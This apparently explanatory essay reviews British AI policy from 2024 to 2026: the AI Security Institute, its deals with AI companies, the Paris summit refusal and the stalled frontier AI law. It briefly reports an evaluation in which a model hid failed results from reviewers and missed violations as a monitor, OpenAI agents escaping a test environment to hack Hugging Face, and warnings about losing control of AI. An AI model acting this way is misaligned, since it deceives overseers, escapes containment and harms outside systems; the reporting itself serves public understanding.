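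Later events partly supported this reading. In June 2025 the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Rachovitsa, the two governments also suggested renaming the international network of AI safety institutes, but the other members refused. The Tech Prosperity Deal that September gave the two institutes a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation", in the words of the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*.

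Britain did not always follow the United States. Rachovitsa notes that Britain helped to lead the network's second and third joint testing exercises, which the United States did not join. In April 2026 Liz Kendall said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Two months later the Institute announced a joint statement with Germany on "advanced AI safety and security", which used the word "safety" in its title again. A wish to please Washington is a plausible motive for the new name and its timing, but it does not explain the later research well, and Kyle did not give it as a reason in his letter or his statement.

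Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, was more concerned about military use. Khlaaf (2025) took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. She argued that such models are vulnerable to cyber-attack and that an enemy could extract sensitive data used to train them. She feared that superficial testing "under the banner of security" would pass these systems before they were ready.

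Kyle described the partnership more narrowly, telling Onwurah that the laboratory and the Institute assessed "dual-use" scientific capabilities, which have both civilian and military applications. The Institute did not certify systems, so it could not formally clear one for the armed forces. Khlaaf's concern about informal reassurance is harder to dismiss, because outsiders cannot easily check advice that one part of the state gives another. The Institute's ties to the intelligence services did become closer. Adam Beaumont, who served as its interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, according to the Institute's website.

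### Budget and testing

Ministers continued to fund the Institute. It received £240 million in the 2025 spending review, 12 per cent of the £2 billion set aside for the Action Plan, based on the figures in Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Burnham's government added £120 million in October 2026 (HM Treasury, 2026, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*). That month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the Institute had "over a hundred exceptional technical experts" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

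In December 2025 the Institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on two years of tests in cyber-security, chemistry, biology and other areas. It found that AI systems were beating researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them, according to the *AI Security Institute* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The help with laboratory work matters more for weapons, because a person can know how to do an experiment and still be unable to carry it out. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, ministers drew attention to the more encouraging finding that the safeguards developers build into their models were improving.

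The Institute's best-known test under Starmer came in April 2026, when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Kendall said many other countries wanted to learn from the work. *Reflections on AISI* also reports that ministers and foreign governments took up the results. The test dealt with security in the sense Kyle had meant in Munich, and on that subject the Institute did what he had promised.

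### The letter of 29 November 2026

Four months after Starmer left office, the Institute's directors gave Burnham a much broader warning. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that there were "no known methods" for making sure a model always does what its developers intend. They believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they "remain highly uncertain". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham had the letter published the next day, and he read out its main conclusion to a parliamentary committee.

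The argument depends on AI companies using AI to build the next generation of models. Each generation could then do more of the work on its successor, until development needed few people or none. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the directors' view that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". Development would speed up while people became less able to monitor it, leaving less time to find and correct mistakes.

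They supported this with company figures. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) says Anthropic reported that AI had led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use of AI in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Neither figure measures how much faster research has become, since an AI system can lead many small tasks without speeding up the hardest ones.

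The Institute's own tests are stronger evidence on oversight. Faisal reports that when the Institute evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model hid failed results from reviewers. When the model reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of them. The figure rose to 51 per cent when it could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Developers use AI to monitor other AI, so a reviewer that misses half the violations is a serious weakness. In 85 per cent of runs, the model suspected that it was being tested, which makes it harder to know how it would behave in ordinary use.

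The letter shows that the Institute had kept the expertise to study loss of control. It is not evidence that Starmer's ministers gave the problem much attention, because they had left office by then and Burnham was already planning to put AI at the centre of Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The concern was not new. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) quotes Jade Leung, who was both the Institute's chief technology officer and Starmer's AI adviser, as saying in May 2026 that what kept her up at night was "the relative speed of the technology" compared with governments. Starmer therefore had an adviser who took the problem seriously, although he said little about it in his own speeches on AI.

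### Agreements with the companies it tests

On the day he renamed the Institute, Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic, which he and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the day before. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agreed to explore how AI could help people find government information and services. Anthropic would share data on how people use its Claude models at work and continue its research with the Institute on AI's capabilities and security risks. The agreement was voluntary and did not commit the government to any purchases.

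Kyle signed a similar agreement with OpenAI in July 2025, which was also not binding. The agreement, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), covered infrastructure, AI Growth Zones and the exchange of information with the Institute, according to MLex's *OpenAI, UK sign strategic partnership for AI infrastructure, security, justice* (2025). TechMarketView's *OpenAI and UK Gov sign new strategic partnership* (2025) reports that OpenAI would also explore investing in British data centres.

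Google DeepMind's agreement, which Kendall signed in December 2025, was more specific than Anthropic's, including about access. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company would give the Institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models for three years and exchange information on signs that AI progress was speeding up. British scientists would get early use of its research tools. Google would also explore a version of Gemini for government departments and try to develop another based on England's national curriculum, which gave the company a possible route into Whitehall and schools.

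The same department was therefore seeking investment and services from these companies while its Institute looked for dangers in their products. On the day the first agreement appeared, Khlaaf had called for evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* raises the concern that officials who depend on a company's tools will be more inclined to favour it in policy. The Google DeepMind agreement partly guards against this. It gives the company no advantage in bidding for contracts, and both sides say they do not intend to create conflicts of interest over future purchases. These terms protect rival bidders, but not an Institute researcher whose findings might embarrass a company that ministers are trying to attract.

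There is a practical case for doing both, because testing was still voluntary and a company with other reasons to stay on good terms with the government had more reason to cooperate. The agreements also did not stop the Institute from reporting bad results about its partners' models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But the public record is not enough to establish whether the Institute ever softened or withheld a finding.

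However, goodwill did not guarantee access. Anthropic was the first of the three to sign, but also the one that reportedly held back Claude Mythos 5.1. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI offered a new government laboratory on biological threats up to £200 million in credits for their models. The AI Security Institute still relied on persuasion. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published that October, said the Institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

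## The Paris refusal and the law that was never introduced

The declaration that Starmer's government refused to sign in Paris on 11 February 2025 would have committed Britain to very little. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good outcomes for workers, sustainability, and international cooperation. It sets no deadlines or penalties and puts no duties on developers. Its practical measures are modest: a platform for public-interest AI projects that nine countries had already founded, help from the International Energy Agency in tracking AI's energy use, and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs.

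The Paris statement has one short paragraph on frontier risk. In it, the signatories commended the earlier summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity". The statement does not mention weapons, cyber-attacks or loss of control, and a footnote limits it to civil uses of AI.

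Sources disagree about how many countries signed. The list that the French presidency issued on the day has 58 numbered entries for countries, but Estonia appears twice, so it names 57. A later copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) adds Cambodia, which makes 58, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives 60 countries, probably because it includes those two bodies. The sustainability news publisher Climate Action gives 61, perhaps because more governments joined afterwards. On every count, the signatories included China, India, Japan, Canada and all 27 members of the European Union.

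### Downing Street's explanation

Starmer's spokesman said the declaration "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). He complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". The government also said it agreed with much of the declaration and had signed other agreements at the summit, including ones on sustainability and cybersecurity.

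Ministers never expanded on this. In July 2025 Lord Effingham, a member of the House of Lords, asked why Britain had not signed. Twycross (2025), replying for the government, repeated the February statement almost word for word. She did not name any sentence that Britain objected to or had wanted to add.

The complaint about security fits the text of the Paris declaration, which has nothing like the Bletchley warning of "catastrophic" harm. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green noticed the same change in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, but called it a "welcome shift away" from talk of existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability and work. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity and wanted more attention to security risks.

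The complaint about governance is weaker, since the Bletchley declaration, which Britain had drafted as host, was no more binding.

Both complaints are also about what the declaration left out. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". A government that finds a harmless text inadequate can sign it and say publicly that it wants more. The declaration's weakness on security explains why ministers had no enthusiasm for it, but not why they thought refusing was worth a quarrel with France, the host.

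### Vance's speech and the charge of following Washington

The other explanation is that Britain refused because the United States did. On the day of the declaration, JD Vance, the American vice president, warned the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off". He wanted governments to put "pro-growth AI policies" first. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) gives the fullest account of his complaints. Vance attacked the European Union's rules on online content and privacy for the costs they put on small companies. He said American AI would stay "free from ideological bias" and not become a tool of censorship. He also warned against buying cheap technology from authoritarian states, which he said meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, which signed the declaration.

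Tasioulas and colleagues report that Vance also suspected large technology companies of calling for safety rules to keep smaller rivals out. They find some merit in this suspicion but doubt that the administration itself would act against the large companies.

Downing Street denied any connection. "This isn't about the US. This is about our own national interest," the spokesman said. Some evidence supports him. Britain's stated reasons differed from those of Vance, who had not complained that the declaration was too weak on security. American officials had reportedly objected to the words "sustainable and inclusive", yet Britain signed a separate text on sustainability at the same summit. Starmer also favoured growth before Trump returned to office, having published the Action Plan a week before the inauguration.

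The circumstances suggest that relations with the United States influenced the refusal. Starmer's spokesperson told Reuters on the day of the declaration that discussions were still going on, so the decision came very late. Trump was putting tariffs on steel, and the BBC reported that Britain did not plan to retaliate immediately because it wanted good relations with his administration. UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners", a reason ministers could not easily have given themselves.

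Tasioulas and colleagues thought Britain refused to sign both because it wanted to align with the United States and because it already preferred lighter regulation than the European Union. This is the most convincing explanation. Starmer's ministers had real doubts about the text, but France, Germany and Japan could have raised the same doubts, and they signed. Britain differed from them most clearly in how much it had staked on American companies and on avoiding a dispute with Trump. No public document proves that this decided the matter.

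In *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, said that Britain "risks undercutting its hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe and ethical AI. He wanted stronger action against AI-generated misinformation, but the declaration made only a general promise on the subject. There is also little sign in later events that Britain's standing suffered. Other governments kept asking the Institute for its expertise, which rested on its testing and not on summit texts. Britain lost more in diplomacy, because it had started the series of summits and then did not sign the main agreement at the third.

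India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told a parliamentary committee just after he returned that the summit's central question had been how to treat adoption and innovation "in sync with the question of trust, security and safety", according to evidence published by the UK Parliament.

### How the bill grew and slipped

The frontier AI bill was a better test of Starmer's intentions than the non-binding declaration, because it would have placed legal duties on companies. Ministers first planned a short bill that would mainly require developers of the most powerful models to hand them to the Institute for testing. Kyle told a Financial Times conference in November 2024 that he also meant to turn the existing voluntary agreements into law and to move the Institute further from ministers' control.

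Under such a law, the Institute would no longer have depended on developers' consent. The law would still have been milder than the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal, because a company that handed over its model could have released it even after a bad report.

The Guardian reported in February 2025, less than two weeks after Paris, that ministers had delayed the bill. They had meant to publish it before Christmas and now did not expect it before the summer. The newspaper's Labour sources said that ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

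This report is the best evidence that Washington influenced British policy on AI, stronger than anything known about the Paris decision. But it doesn't explain the whole delay, because ministers had already left the bill out of the King's Speech in July 2024, almost four months before Trump won the American election. His victory gave them another reason to wait, and probably a more pressing one.

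By June 2025 the plan had changed again. The Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill, covering copyright as well as safety, in the next session of Parliament. Ministers needed to offer something to the peers who had voted against them on copyright, but combining the two subjects was a poor way to get a testing law. The original bill affected a handful of companies, and both main parties had accepted its principle. Copyright was far more divisive, and ministers had no agreed answer to it, so the testing duty had to wait until copyright was settled.

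In July 2025, Twycross still described the government as "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation". She said the legislation had to "fit within a broader global approach to AI security", work with other countries' rules, encourage innovation and keep the burden on business low. Labour's manifesto had set no such conditions. The first condition meant the government could delay a bill for as long as there was no global approach, and five months earlier Britain had turned down the only general statement on offer.

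Kyle had planned his larger bill for the session that opened with the King's Speech of 2026. He had left the department by then, and Starmer's ministers did not introduce it. The Guardian reported in September 2026 that, late in Starmer's premiership, the government had been working on compulsory pre-release testing, and that the work lapsed as he fell from power. If so, his government had returned after two years to roughly the bill it started with.

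### Whether waiting was right

Ministers had respectable reasons not to legislate early. The science of testing was young, and the Institute declined to certify any model as safe. A law that named particular tests or thresholds in 2024 might have been out of date by 2026, when developers were releasing agents that could act for long periods without supervision. Most of the leading developers were American or Chinese, so British officials would have found it hard to enforce a law against them. A company annoyed by the law could have stopped cooperating with the Institute, or released its models later in Britain than elsewhere. If the United States and the European Union had later written different rules, Britain would have had to rewrite its own.

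These arguments are good against detailed safety standards but much less convincing against the short bill that Kyle first planned. Parliament could have required developers to hand over models without deciding what a safe model looks like, and the Institute could have changed its tests as it learned more. Most of Vance's complaint about competition would not have applied either, because the bill covered only the few largest developers and not start-ups. The risk to cooperation was still a real objection, though companies were already deciding for themselves how much access to give.

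Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the House of Commons science committee, pressed for binding rules. In July 2026, the month Starmer left office, several OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI had signed a partnership with Kyle a year earlier. In her letter to Narayan that September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah asked what developers had to report after such an incident and whether voluntary commitments "remain sufficient". A duty to submit finished models for testing might not have prevented the incident, since the agents escaped while OpenAI was running its own tests. The incident is better evidence for compulsory reporting and containment rules.

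Onwurah also wrote in the same letter that Clifford, the author of the Action Plan, had taken a "global lobbying role" at Anthropic while staying on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. She saw a "clear conflict of interest", because the agency spends public money on AI research. Clifford took the role after he had left Downing Street, and it does not show that his earlier advice was biased. But it makes it harder for the government to reassure people who already thought it was too close to the companies.

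Others asked for more than Onwurah did. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a new AI law and an oversight body with real powers over the whole supply chain. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter from more than 70 MPs and peers supporting a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The government, by then led by Burnham, said a ban was not the right approach.

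### Burnham's position

Burnham's ministers inherited the unkept promise. Narayan at first defended the lack of a law by arguing that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, thought Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer that trains on unlicensed work in Britain risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a ban. More importantly, British copyright law does not stop a company from training a model in California and selling it to British customers, and those are the models the Institute tests.

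On 18 November 2026 a House of Commons committee with a Labour majority set out what was missing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised the Institute but found that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". It listed ten gaps. Among them were:

- no legal power to get access to models;
- no independent check on developers' safety claims;
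- no duty to report incidents;
- no power to restrict or halt a release;
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

The short bill of 2024 would have filled the first of these and perhaps part of the second. The committee wanted targeted laws and a general duty on developers to prevent harm, and it argued that people would not adopt AI they did not trust. Starmer's ministers had also presented safety and growth as compatible, but had mostly treated regulation as something that could slow growth.

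Twelve days later Burnham went before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees. An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, had forced some of its services offline the previous Friday, and he said the attackers had used AI. He quoted the Institute's warning about loss of control and set out four principles. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage the risks. Governments should get the most benefit from AI while keeping it from people who would misuse it.

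Burnham also credited a Conservative predecessor for the Institute's founding, telling the Liaison Committee, "It is credit to Rishi Sunak, to be honest" (*Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026). He did not mention Starmer in that answer. In a longer extract in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham said people at the AI companies, including Anthropic, had told him "intervention is needed". The Prime Minister's Office announced that Burnham would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20.

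Burnham had moved much closer to Sunak's emphasis, but he did not promise a law. "Principles are not laws," wrote Khan (2026) in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*. The one partial exception was a clause the government had proposed in October for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would give ministers powers over AI companies anywhere in the world, including wide discretion to inspect them and test their systems, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Ministers could choose whether to use these powers, so the clause would not oblige every frontier developer to submit to testing before release, but it would go further than anything Starmer's government put to Parliament.

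On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, ruled out the wider duty. He told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). His main worry was that Britain would lose "access to the frontier models" if it legislated. He argued that no country could pass such a law alone, and that having rules but no companies to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that officials feared the Institute would lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

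Reynolds's argument about the risk to access combined two kinds of access. British businesses and public services buy access to released models, and a company that withdrew from Britain would lose those customers. Britain is a small enough market that some companies might delay a release, but a short test by an institute they already work with is a weak reason to leave. The Institute's access before release is more fragile, because companies grant it voluntarily. Yet Anthropic had reportedly withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 that autumn even though no British law required testing. Liam Byrne, who chaired the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called that week for testing before release to become the norm, but had not said it should be a legal duty.
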